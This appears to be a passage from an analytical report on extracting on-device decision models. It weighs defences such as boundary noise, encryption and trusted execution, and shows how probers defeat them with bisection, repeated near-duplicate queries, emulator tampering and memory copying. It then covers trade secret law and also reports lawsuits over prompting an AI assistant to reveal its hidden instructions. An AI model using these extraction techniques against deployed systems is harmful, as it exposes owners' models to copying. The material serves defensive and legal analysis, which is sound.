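Detection depends on the assumption that an attacker cannot copy the model from memory. Atrey and colleagues write that SODA thwarts extraction in both white-box and black-box settings, but it handles the white-box setting by encrypting the model so that the attacker has only black-box access, and the app must decrypt the model in memory to run it. *PRADA* makes a similar assumption and expects special hardware to enforce it. SODA has no such hardware, and Miao and colleagues copied a model with 55 hidden layers out of Chrome's memory. Someone who did the same with SODA's encoder and service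 model could run both on another computer, where no detector would count the queries.

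## Keeping the rule off the device or blurring its edges

A detector can stop only the people it recognises as probing the model. Other defences apply to every user and limit what anyone can learn from the app. Some hide the names of the offers, some hide the exact thresholds, and some hide the model's parameters, so a company has to decide which of these it most wants to keep secret.

### Codes on the phone and offers on the server

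In 2022, Atrey and colleagues suggested splitting the decision between the phone and the company's server. The phone runs the model, which returns only a meaningless code, and the server keeps the list that turns codes into offers. The app has to connect each time it produces a new code, so the company can count and limit these connections.

At the invented bank, the phone would return code 4 for the genuine customer, and the server would reply "cash-back card". If her circumstances didn't change, the app could reuse that reply offline. Few honest people would need more than three codes in a year, so the server could refuse a fourth. A prober who wanted all six names would then need two accounts.

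The codes still reveal nearly everything else. Path-finding recovers every threshold, and which customers get each code, with about 200 offline queries. The prober would know that code 6 goes only to people who earn at least 80,000 dollars and have been with the bank for 114 months, and could guess that it stands for a loyalty reward. The split also doesn't protect against goal A-2, because two inputs with the same code get the same offer.

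The bank could make the codes less informative by using more of them than it has offers. With 20 codes, it could add decoy thresholds, such as one at 41,000 dollars that separates two codes for the same cash-back card. The prober would find the decoys along with the real thresholds, and he would need up to 20 connections to tell them apart. But extra codes can also help him if the bank gives each leaf of a decision tree its own code. The codes would then work like the leaf identifiers in the attack by Tramèr and colleagues and expose exceptions that the offers alone would hide.

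The server could also reject any code that didn't fit the customer's records, which would stop made-up customers. But a server with those records could make the whole decision itself, leaving the bank little reason to put a model on the phone. Adobe Target's hybrid mode avoids this problem by keeping some complete rules on the server.

### Random answers near the boundary

A company can instead let the phone make the whole decision and falsify some of the answers. Most answers reveal almost nothing about where a threshold lies, so flipping answers everywhere would harm many customers for little gain. Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2019), in *BDPL*, proposed flipping only the answers close to the decision boundary. Their "boundary differentially private layer" sits between the model and the user, and works only for models with two labels.

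The company chooses a distance Δ, and the boundary zone contains every input closer than Δ to the boundary. To test an input, the layer raises and lowers each feature by Δ, one at a time, and runs the model on each altered copy. If any copy gets a different label, the input is in the zone. A model with d features needs up to 2d extra runs per query. The test is exact if the boundary is flat nearby and the company measures distance by adding up the sizes of the changes in all the features. With ordinary straight-line distance, it misses part of the zone.

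Inside the zone, the layer keeps the true label with probability

p = 1/2 + √(e^(2ε) − 1) / (2 + 2e^ε)

and flips it otherwise. The company sets ε, and a smaller value means more noise. At ε = 1 the layer flips 16% of the answers in the zone, and at ε = 0.01 it flips 46.5%, almost a coin toss.

The formula comes from comparing two answers. If the prober sees the same label twice, the true labels match if the layer kept both or flipped both, which has probability p² + (1 − p)², and differ if it flipped exactly one, which has probability 2p(1 − p). Setting the ratio of these two probabilities to e^ε and solving for p gives the formula. If the prober had no idea beforehand whether the true labels of two inputs in the zone match, the odds that they do stay between e^(−ε) and e^ε after he sees both answers. At ε = 0.01, he can be at most 50.25% sure whether they match.

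### What the noise costs a loan applicant

The layer can protect the invented bank's loan rule, which has two labels and approves anyone who scores above 40. Zheng and colleagues scaled features from −1 to 1 and used Δ = 1/8 in their main tests. On the bank's scales, that equals a change of 6,250 dollars in income, 7.5 months in tenure or 6.25 points in utilisation. The income change moves the score most, by 6.25, so the protected zone covers scores from 33.75 to 46.25.

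The genuine customer scores 44, and the bank should approve her. But she is in the zone, so at ε = 0.01 the app has a 46.5% chance of refusing her. If customers were spread evenly over the whole range, about 11% would be in the zone, and about 5% of all customers would get the wrong answer.

Zheng and colleagues tested the layer on a mushroom dataset and a census dataset, each with a logistic regression and a small neural network. An attacker located boundary points by line search and trained a copy of the model. At the same settings, the layer reduced the copy's agreement with the original on inputs in the zone by up to 12 percentage points. Flipping answers at random everywhere protected the zone 5 to 7 points less for the same overall agreement. In three of the four tests, over 80% of the answers stayed correct after 20,000 queries.

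The protection became significant only after about 5,000 queries, far more than a prober needs to rebuild the bank's card rule.

### Finding the threshold despite the noise

Zheng and colleagues overstate their guarantee when they write that an adversary cannot learn the boundary to better than a chosen precision "no matter how many queries are issued". The guarantee covers only pairs of answers, and a prober can combine many more than two. Their simulated attacker trained an ordinary copy on the noisy labels and made no attempt to remove the noise.

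The layer stores its answer to each input in the zone, so repeating a query returns the same answer. But the prober can change the income by one cent, which gives a new input with the same true label and a fresh random flip. At ε = 0.01, the prober needs about 1,100 such queries to determine the true label with 99% confidence. Narrowing the zone's 12,500-dollar income range to 100 dollars takes seven rounds of 1,100 queries, or about 7,700 in total. With six extra model runs per query, that would take about five seconds on a phone.

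He can do it with far fewer queries by looking for the edges of the noisy zone. Answers outside the zone are never random, so if ten incomes a cent apart all get the same label, they are almost certainly outside. Inside the zone, this happens about once in 400 times. Starting from the genuine customer, he bisects upwards and downwards and finds that the noise stops at 41,750 and 54,250 dollars. The threshold is halfway between them, at 48,000 dollars. The whole search takes about 190 queries.

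Repeated queries can undermine defences that rely on randomness. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) protects the scores of image classifiers, and its main version is deterministic because an attacker could expose a randomised one by repeating an input until two different outputs appeared. In *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2020) attacked Zheng and colleagues' layer, among other defences, by repeating each query and averaging the answers, doubling the number of repeats until the estimate was precise enough. The copied models agreed with the originals more than 80% of the time on all four datasets, almost as often as without protection.

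Yan and colleagues also proposed a remedy, a monitor that estimates how much a user has learnt and adds more noise as the estimate rises. It kept the copies' accuracy between 50% and 60%, while the protected model's own accuracy ranged from about 84% to 96%, depending on the settings. To run the monitor, an app would need a reliable record of past queries.

### Noise that the prober controls

On a phone, the prober may not need statistics. To flip 46.5% of the answers, an app might draw a random number between 0 and 1 and flip the label if the number is below 0.465. A prober who runs the app in software that imitates a phone can make the random number generator return 0.99 every time and get the true label for every query. He can also erase the stored answers by restoring the app to an earlier state.

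Response time can also reveal the zone. The published procedure stops testing altered copies as soon as one gets a different label, so inputs in the zone usually need fewer model runs than those outside it.

The company could remove the random number generator by calculating each flip from the input and a secret key. The same input would then always get the same answer, so restoring the app would change nothing. Unless the company also protected the key, the prober could read it from memory. Even if the key were protected, he could still average over neighbouring incomes, because each would have its own flip. Giving whole blocks of neighbouring incomes the same flip would defeat averaging, but the blocks would become part of the rule. The prober could map them by bisection and learn exactly which customers the app approves. A customer in a flipped block would get the wrong answer every time.

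A defence can falsify a model's scores without changing the decisions customers receive. *ADS-C* (Ullah and Khojasteh, 2026) alters the probabilities that a classifier returns as much as possible without changing its top label. Copies trained on the altered probabilities lost 17.4 percentage points of accuracy on a dataset of small photographs with 100 classes. An attacker who used only the labels did as well as he would have without the defence. The defence therefore makes no difference for an app that shows only the chosen offer.

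### Whether a bank may randomise

Companies often randomise marketing offers, as the telecommunications retailer did in its A/B tests, and a bank that occasionally shows a travel card instead of a fee waiver does much the same. But the noise can affect some offers much more than others. If the bank extended the layer to its card rule, with Δ equal to 7.5 months, every customer entitled to the fee waiver would be in the zone, because they all have between 114 and 120 months of tenure, and nearly half of them would get the travel card.

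Refusing a loan at random is harder to defend. Where the law requires lenders to give reasons for a refusal, the bank would have to say that the app changed the answer to confuse competitors. It could avoid unjustified refusals by only changing refusals into approvals, but then it would lend to people it considers bad risks, and the prober could find the threshold by looking for the income at which refusals stop completely.

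Noise near the boundary doesn't hide the list of offers. Among the bank's high earners, it would raise the share of random queries that return the fee waiver from 5% to about 5.6%, so a prober would find the rarest offer slightly sooner.

### Models that wear out

Atrey and colleagues suggested a model that degrades with use but didn't test it. Its advantage over a fixed query limit is that the prober may not notice the change and may record false answers as true. He can guard against this by repeating his genuine query every few minutes. If the customer who always got the cash-back card suddenly gets something else, the prober can discard the recent answers and reinstall the app.

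The noise can also help him find every offer. If a worn-out model picked evenly at random among the bank's six offers, he would see all six after about 15 queries on average, compared with 101 from the intact model. He would learn nothing more about who gets which offer.

An honest customer who opens the app every week makes 52 queries a year, about as many as the simulated probers in the tests of SODA. She has no such checks, so she can't know when her offers have become random. A query limit with a clear message would protect as much of the rule without misleading anyone.

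### Surplus data

The group also proposed hindering black-box probing by collecting data that the model doesn't use, but this only makes each random query slower. The prober can also guess that a bank's rule depends on income and vary that while leaving the phone's language and screen size at their real values.

Adding decoy inputs burdens honest customers more than it burdens someone probing the model. An app that collects 10,000 items to conceal the three that matter gives up much of the privacy that made an on-device model attractive. Any delay from handling so many inputs would also affect honest customers.

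### Models that compute on encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. In the version that Atrey and colleagues suggested, the phone would hold an encrypted model, and only the company would have the key. For the loan rule, the phone would multiply the customer's features by the encrypted weights and add up the products to get an encrypted score. The bank's server would then decrypt the score and make the decision.

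This protects much more than the codes do. The prober can't read the weights, and model inversion fails because he can't see how the score responds to his changes. Encryption of this kind normally adds randomness, so two results look different even when the scores are equal. He therefore can't compare answers offline, and every query in a bisection or random search needs the server. Rebuilding the card rule by path-finding would take about 200 connections.

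The bank could no longer answer offline, which was one reason for having a model on the phone. It would also learn each customer's score, though not her income or tenure. Calculating with encrypted numbers is also slow. *TensorShield* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) explains that researchers have turned to trusted execution environments mainly because they are more efficient.

### Models inside a protected part of the processor

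An app can also decrypt and run its model inside a trusted execution environment, such as TrustZone, which most Arm-based phone processors have. TrustZone divides the processor and memory into an ordinary side and a protected side. Programs on the ordinary side, including the operating system, can't read protected memory. This would block the memory copying that defeated Chrome's filters.

The protected side normally has little memory and can't use the phone's AI accelerator, so large models run slowly there. Researchers have dealt with this in three ways.

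*TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs entire language models in TrustZone. A straightforward version delayed the start by up to 11.6 seconds for a model with eight gigabytes of parameters, because it first had to free memory, load the model and decrypt it. The paper's system does this work while the model is computing, and it lets the protected side temporarily use the accelerator. Compared with an unprotected model on the same board, the wait for the first word grew by 5.2% to 28.3% on average, and text generation slowed by 1.3% to 4.9%.

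Companies often build their models from public ones, so an attacker already has a good approximation of many weights. *TensorShield*, by Sun and colleagues, identifies the weights that matter most for the model's decisions and protects only those. It was on average 5.85 times as fast as earlier systems that protected every layer, with almost the same security.

*Amulet* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) runs the calculation on the ordinary graphics processor but disguises the numbers. The protected side multiplies each weight matrix W by secret random matrices and releases only the product, Q⁻¹WS. For each query, it disguises the input, passes it out, and removes the disguise from the result. The disguised model took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long to run as an unprotected one, but was eight to nine times as fast as running the model entirely on the protected side. Disguising the weights also enlarged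 the files, by 32% for a small image network and by 204% for a large one.

Lighter disguises have failed. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (August 2026), in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, broke a scheme called ArrowCloak without querying the model, rebuilding classifiers that agreed with the originals on 94.39% to 99.54% of test inputs. Zhou, Li and colleagues (September 2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, showed that ArrowCloak and two other schemes share a weakness. All three reorder the columns of a weight matrix, rescale them and add simple masks, but much of each column's direction survives, so an attacker can match it to the public model the company started from. Zhou and colleagues added two stronger disguises that defeated their attack, but did not test them against an attack designed for the new scheme.

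A pricing model is easier to protect if a bank trains it from scratch on its own customers' data, because there is no public version to match it against. A network as small as the one that Atrey and colleagues trained in 2022 might also fit on the protected side without any disguise. However, phone makers generally control access to that side, and a website can't normally place its own code there.

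### What a perfectly hidden model still reveals

Mao and colleagues prove that the disguised numbers contain no information about the weights. In the notation of information theory,

I(W; O) = 0,

where W stands for the weights and O for everything the attacker observes outside the protected side during the calculation. The label that the user finally gets is not part of O. It has to depend on the weights, because otherwise the app would make the same offers whatever model the bank had trained. Each label can therefore reveal something about the rule, however well the bank hides the weights.

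Sun and colleagues aim only to ensure that an attacker who would otherwise have full access sees just the labels. Mao and colleagues write that query attacks are hard to stop because they "only require the model to function normally". An attacker who sees only labels can still learn a great deal, as the coupon-collector searches and bisections showed. Chandrasekaran and colleagues cite an algorithm that recovers a linear rule with d features to within an error of ε from about 2d·log(1/ε) labels. For the bank's loan rule and an error of 0.001, that is fewer than 100 labels.

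Hiding the weights therefore protects a neural network well against exact copying but does little for a small pricing rule.

A trusted execution environment could protect the rule better if it also counted queries. The bank could keep the model, the count and the secret key for any noise inside it, and limit each phone to 20 offers a month, even offline. The phone would also have to prevent its owner from restoring an old count. Path-finding on the card rule would then take one phone ten months, or ten phones one month. The limit would delay a determined competitor and affect very few honest customers.

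### The defences compared

The table groups threshold searches with goal A-2 because just finding altered inputs that keep their label is easy under every defence that lets the phone show its answer.

| Defence | Secret it protects | Effect on A-1 (listing outputs) | Effect on A-2 and threshold searches | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codes decoded on a server | Names of the offers | Prober sees all codes offline, but each name needs a connection | None | A connection for each new code |
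| Noise near the boundary | Exact thresholds | None, or slight help to the prober | About 190 queries for one threshold instead of 10 | Wrong answers near thresholds; up to 2d extra model runs |
| Model that degrades with use | Who gets which offer | Random answers may complete the list sooner | Stops long searches until the prober resets the app | Random offers for frequent honest users |
| Surplus data | Which features matter | Slower queries, same number | One more query for each doubling of the data | More personal data collected |
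| Homomorphic encryption | Parameters and answers | Every query needs a connection | Every query needs a connection | No offline use; slow calculation |
| Trusted execution environment | Parameters | None | None | From a few per cent more time to 4.8 times as much |
| Query limit inside a trusted execution environment | Parameters and, for a time, the rule | Common offers appear within the limit, while rare ones take months | Whole rule takes months or many phones | Occasional refusals; needs the phone maker's cooperation |

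## What the law allows and who gains when rules come out

The invented bank's lawyers may still contact someone who rebuilds its card rule on his own phone, probably to accuse him of taking a trade secret, which is valuable information that a business keeps confidential. Unlike patent law, which binds even people who arrive at an invention independently, trade secret law binds mainly those who got the information wrongfully, so much depends on whether querying a model is wrongful.

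### The test in US law

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets companies sue over trade secrets in US federal courts. Under the definition on govinfo, the US government's publication site, information is a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. It must also be valuable because people who could profit from it don't generally know it and can't readily ascertain it "through proper means".

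A company that ships its rule in a readable file would have trouble showing that it took reasonable measures to keep the rule secret, as would the websites whose Optimizely scripts spelled out their target groups. The bank could encrypt its file, but its card rule might still not qualify as a trade secret because path-finding can recover it in about 200 queries, or a fiftieth of a second on a phone. If querying is a proper means of learning the rule, a competitor can readily ascertain it, and the bank has no secret to protect. The exact weights of a neural network are much safer on this point because they take billions of queries to recover. The act gives no number of queries at which information stops being readily ascertainable.

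The owner must also show misappropriation, for example that someone acquired the secret by improper means and knew or should have known that the means were improper. In the U.S. Code (2021), improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, breach of a duty to maintain secrecy, and electronic espionage. They exclude reverse engineering, independent derivation and "any other lawful means of acquisition". Reverse engineering means working out how a finished product works, and feeding made-up customer data to an app fits that description well.

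### The test in EU law

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016) has a similar definition of a trade secret. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, summarises its three conditions: the information is secret, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

The directive is more explicit than the US act about testing. Article 3 lists lawful ways to acquire a trade secret, including the "observation, study, disassembly or testing" of a product that is publicly available or lawfully held by someone with no valid legal duty to limit what they learn. Querying an app from a public app store seems to count as this kind of testing.

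Conti (2019), in *Italy jurisdiction report*, reads the article as permitting reverse engineering unless a contract restricts it. The directive's introduction supports this reading, but the article can be read differently. The words about a legal duty follow those about lawful possession, so they may not apply to products available to the public. On that reading, the bank couldn't use its licence terms to turn testing a free app into a trade secret violation.

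The introduction adds that other laws can limit such contracts. The EU's software directive may be one of them. Article 5 lets anyone with the right to use a program observe, study or test how it works to find the ideas behind it, as long as they do only what they are entitled to do, such as running it. Another article voids contract terms that take this right away. However, these provisions concern copyright in programs, so their effect on a trade secret claim is uncertain. A model's weights are also arguably data rather than a program.

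### An insurance database taken quote by quote

In the most relevant US case, *Compulife v. Newman*, competitors copied a database by querying it. Diaz, Colomar Garcia and colleagues (2024), lawyers for one of the losing defendants, reprinted the main rulings in their request for the US Supreme Court to hear the case (*Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*).

Compulife keeps an encrypted database of life insurance rates and sells access to insurance agents. It also runs a public website, Term4Sale, where anyone can enter a birth date, sex, smoking status and a few other details and get free quotes. In September 2016, competitors used a bot to send the site more than 800,000 requests in four days, covering every combination of personal details for one ZIP code in New York and one in Florida. By one estimate, the bot collected 43.5 million quotes, which the competitors used on their own websites.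 Compulife had set no limit on queries, and the site had no terms of use.

In 2018, the trial judge ruled for the competitors. Every quote was public, he reasoned, so taking quotes could not be taking a secret. In 2020, the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama, vacated that part of his decision. The appeal judges reasoned as follows:

1. The database as a whole can be a secret even if no single quote is. Trade secret law protects compilations, and that protection would mean nothing if anyone could take a compilation piece by piece.
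2. Compulife had implicitly allowed the world to get as many quotes "as is humanly possible". A bot can collect far more than that.
3. A method can be improper without breaking any other law. The judges relied on a 1970 case about photographers who took pictures of a DuPont methanol plant from a plane. They had flown in public airspace, but the court still found their method improper.

The appeal judges left a new trial to decide whether the bot had taken enough and whether its use was improper. In 2021, the second trial judge answered yes to both and awarded Compulife about $184,000, plus twice that amount as punishment. The award also covered an earlier episode in which one competitor got Compulife's software by misleading the company about his business.

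In August 2024, the Eleventh Circuit upheld the trade secret judgment and sent a copyright claim back to the trial court. The judges stressed that automated collection "may be perfectly legitimate", but objected that the competitors had copied the order of Compulife's code so that their bot could get millions of answers. WilmerHale's *Readily Ascertainable* (2025) reports that the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in February 2025.

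### Objections to the ruling

*A Closer Look at a Troubling Anti-Scraping Ruling from Spring* (McCarthy, 2020) called the 2020 decision the first by a federal appeals court in more than half a decade to widen liability for automated collection. Diaz and colleagues argue that the later emphasis on copied code doesn't separate good bots from bad ones, because every bot has to use the variable names a site expects, and any visitor can find them in the page's source. They also argue that the judges replaced the federal act's exemption for "any other lawful means" with a vaguer standard of their own.

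The judges also didn't decide whether reverse engineering is a defence. This gap matters more for on-device models, because reverse engineering is the first defence that someone who probed the bank's app would raise. The judges analysed Florida's trade secret statute, which has no express exemption for reverse engineering, and assumed that federal law would give the same result because the parties seemed to agree. They said in a footnote that they didn't need to address reverse engineering because the defendants hadn't argued that they had done any.

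The law firm Proskauer warns in *Court Rules That Scraping of Public Data by Competitor Constitutes Trade Secret* (2024) that another court may decide that public availability rules out misappropriation.

### From Compulife's server to the prober's phone

At one query a minute, a patient person could send the 200 path-finding queries for the card rule by hand in under three and a half hours. Under the "humanly possible" standard, even the Compulife judges might not object to that. Approximating a small neural network from its labels took 108,200 queries on average, or about 1,800 hours by hand, so the same standard would make that copy risky.

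The standard is also a poor fit for a model on a phone. Compulife's site was open to the public, but the company owned the server and could have limited how much each visitor took. The bank has given its model to the customer. Taking apart a lawfully obtained product is the usual example of reverse engineering, and using a program to query the model faster doesn't obviously change that.

Parts of the case favour the bank, though. Compulife sold a version of its software that put an encrypted copy of the database on each customer's computer, and the judges still accepted that the database was a secret, so shipping an encrypted model doesn't automatically end its protection. The judges also wrote that if precautions were reasonable, "it doesn't matter that the defendant found a way to circumvent them". A query limit or a detector like SODA might therefore still help the bank in court, even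 though a skilled prober could get around it.

### What licence terms add

Compulife's paying customers had licences, whereas anyone can download an app from an app store. The bank can make each user accept terms that forbid reverse engineering and automated queries. In the US, breaching a duty to maintain secrecy is an improper means of acquiring a trade secret, so the bank would argue that its terms create such a duty. But a promise not to probe an app may not be a promise to keep its rule secret. If a court decided that it wasn't, the bank could still sue users who had accepted the terms for breach of contract. It could not sue a coupon site that published the rule without installing the app.

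Terms that impose no confidentiality may weaken the owner's claim to have taken reasonable measures. Mondaq's *Trinidad v. OpenAI* describes a January 2026 ruling that dismissed a woman's claim that OpenAI had taken ideas she developed in its chatbot. The judge dismissed it because she had voluntarily shared the ideas with a company that owed her no confidentiality. The ruling isn't binding on other courts, and a bank that encrypts its model discloses much less than she did.

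Recent lawsuits over AI models have also depended on contracts. OpenEvidence, which runs an AI assistant for medical questions, sued its rival Doximity in 2025 over attempts to extract the assistant's hidden instructions. Steptoe's *Refining IP Strategy for AI Models* reports that Doximity's side admitted to having queries about the instructions submitted, but argued that they couldn't be secret if anyone could ask for them. OpenEvidence then dropped its trade secret claims, so the court never decided whether asking such questions is an improper means of obtaining a trade secret. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence, Doximity Advance Dispute Over AI Platform Access*, the judge let the claims for breach of contract, computer fraud and unjust enrichment go ahead.

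In another suit, OpenEvidence accused Veracity Health of using more than 600 tailored questions to build a model that imitated its own. OpenEvidence brought no trade secret claim there either. Steptoe's lawyers suggest this may be because anyone who asks a model a question can see its answer. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025) reports that the companies settled in autumn 2025. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, still treats the central question as open. Courts may see prompting a model for its instructions as a breach of duty, or as something closer to reverse engineering.

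OpenEvidence has a basis for its computer fraud claim because its assistant runs on the company's own servers. That claim would be much harder to make against someone who queries a copy on their own phone.

### Who gains and who loses

A competitor that knows the card rule can target customers near its cutoffs. It might offer a cash-back card to people just above 50% utilisation, whom the bank moves to a balance transfer, and so give those customers a choice. But if every bank could read every other bank's rule, rivals would match a better offer within days, so banks would have less reason to make one.

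Coupon sites earn money by telling readers which offers exist and who qualifies. Their readers gain, and the bank gives discounts to people who would have signed up without them. Some customers may also lose. Suppose the balance transfer costs the bank 200 dollars per customer and 250 of its 1,000 customers get it, for a total of 50,000 dollars. If 100 others learn the threshold and put enough purchases on their cards to cross it, the total rises to 70,000 dollars. The bank may then withdraw the offer from people who needed it to manage their debts.

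Fraudsters gain most from learning the rules when the company acts on the input without checking it, as with Chrome's phishing filter. They gain less from learning the rules for card offers, because the bank can ask for a payslip.

Auditors such as journalists, regulators and consumer groups gain a test they rarely have. With a model on a phone, one person can change only a customer's postcode and see whether the offer changes. When prices come from a server that knows each account's history, the same test requires many real accounts.

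### Outsiders who compared prices

A test of the grocery delivery service Instacart shows how much work this takes. For *Same Cart, Different Price*, published in December 2025, Groundwork Collaborative, Consumer Reports and More Perfect Union had 437 volunteers in four US cities look up the same items from the same shops at the same time. This meant that ordinary price changes over the day couldn't explain any differences. About three-quarters of the items had more than one price, and the highest price was up to 23% above the lowest. Instacart said its price tests were random and didn't use personal data, and it ended them later that month.

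The test showed that customers saw different prices, but not why. A random draw and a rule based on personal data can produce the same spread of prices. Telling them apart requires checking whether some characteristic of the shoppers predicts their prices, and a few hundred volunteers may be too few to reveal a weak pattern. Anyone who had the pricing program could find the reason by inspecting the program or querying it.

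An older investigation, *The Tiger Mom Tax* (2015), came closer to probing a rule. Angwin, Mattu and Larson of the news organisation ProPublica collected the prices that the Princeton Review, a test preparation company, quoted for online tutoring in different US ZIP codes. The same package cost between 6,600 and 8,400 dollars. The journalists combined the prices with census data and found that Asian customers were almost twice as likely as others to get a higher quote. The company said that prices reflected its costs and local competition. Its rule apparently used only location, so reading the rule would not have revealed this effect without data on who lived where. A prober likewise needs realistic profiles to estimate who gets the bank's offers.

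Surveys like this collect many answers automatically, which is riskier after *Compulife* if the pricing rule counts as a trade secret. US law protects auditors who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law, but not those who publish it. The EU directive protects more disclosures, with exceptions for freedom of expression and for revealing wrongdoing in the public interest.

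### Arguments for secrecy and for openness

Companies argue that they pay for the experiments behind a rule, and that a rival who copies it benefits for free. This is a fair complaint about the thresholds, though the rival doesn't learn how well they work and has different customers. Companies also argue that people would cheat if they knew the rule. This is convincing for a filter that judges pictures or web pages, but weaker for the card rule, because someone who pays off debt to get below 50% utilisation may really have become a safer borrower.

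The argument for openness is that a customer sees only her own offer, so she can't tell whether a neighbour got a better one or whether she was denied the travel card because of a wrong entry in her records. Unlawful discrimination can also go unnoticed when nobody outside the company can compare customers. Some judges worry about companies that control who may collect information. In *X v. Bright Data* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed a social network's suit against a data-collection company and repeated an appeal court's warning about "information monopolies". That warning concerned data that the platforms made public but did not own, whereas a bank's rule is its own work.

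A regulator could inspect the model for discrimination in confidence, without every threshold being published, and a customer mainly needs the reasons for her own result. Competitors would learn much less from either disclosure than from the complete rule.

### What companies must disclose

Rules specific to algorithmic pricing require companies to disclose that they personalise prices, but not how. Since November 2025, New York has required sellers to display the sentence "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data" when an algorithm uses a customer's personal data to set a price. Violations can cost up to 1,000 dollars each. The law exempts many financial institutions, so the invented bank would probably not have to comply. In the EU, online sellers have had to tell consumers about automated price personalisation since 2022, and a similar duty for financial services sold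 at a distance was due to apply from June 2026.

EU data protection law goes further for automated decisions that seriously affect a person, such as refusing a loan. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of a customer who was refused a mobile phone contract costing ten euros a month after an automated credit check. According to Steptoe, people have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" even when the company claims trade secrets, though not necessarily to a complex explanation of the algorithm. If the company objects, it must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the person's right to the information against the company's interest in secrecy.

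The judges also suggested that a company could tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. For a simple model, such counterfactual explanations can reveal the rule. Suppose a bank refuses a loan to an applicant with an income of 42,000 dollars, 40 months of tenure and 35% utilisation. In a full answer, the bank would tell her that it would have approved the loan if her income had been just over 48,000 dollars, or her tenure just over 52 months, or her utilisation just under 27.5%. If she knows that the rule adds up weighted features, she can reconstruct all of it from these three figures.
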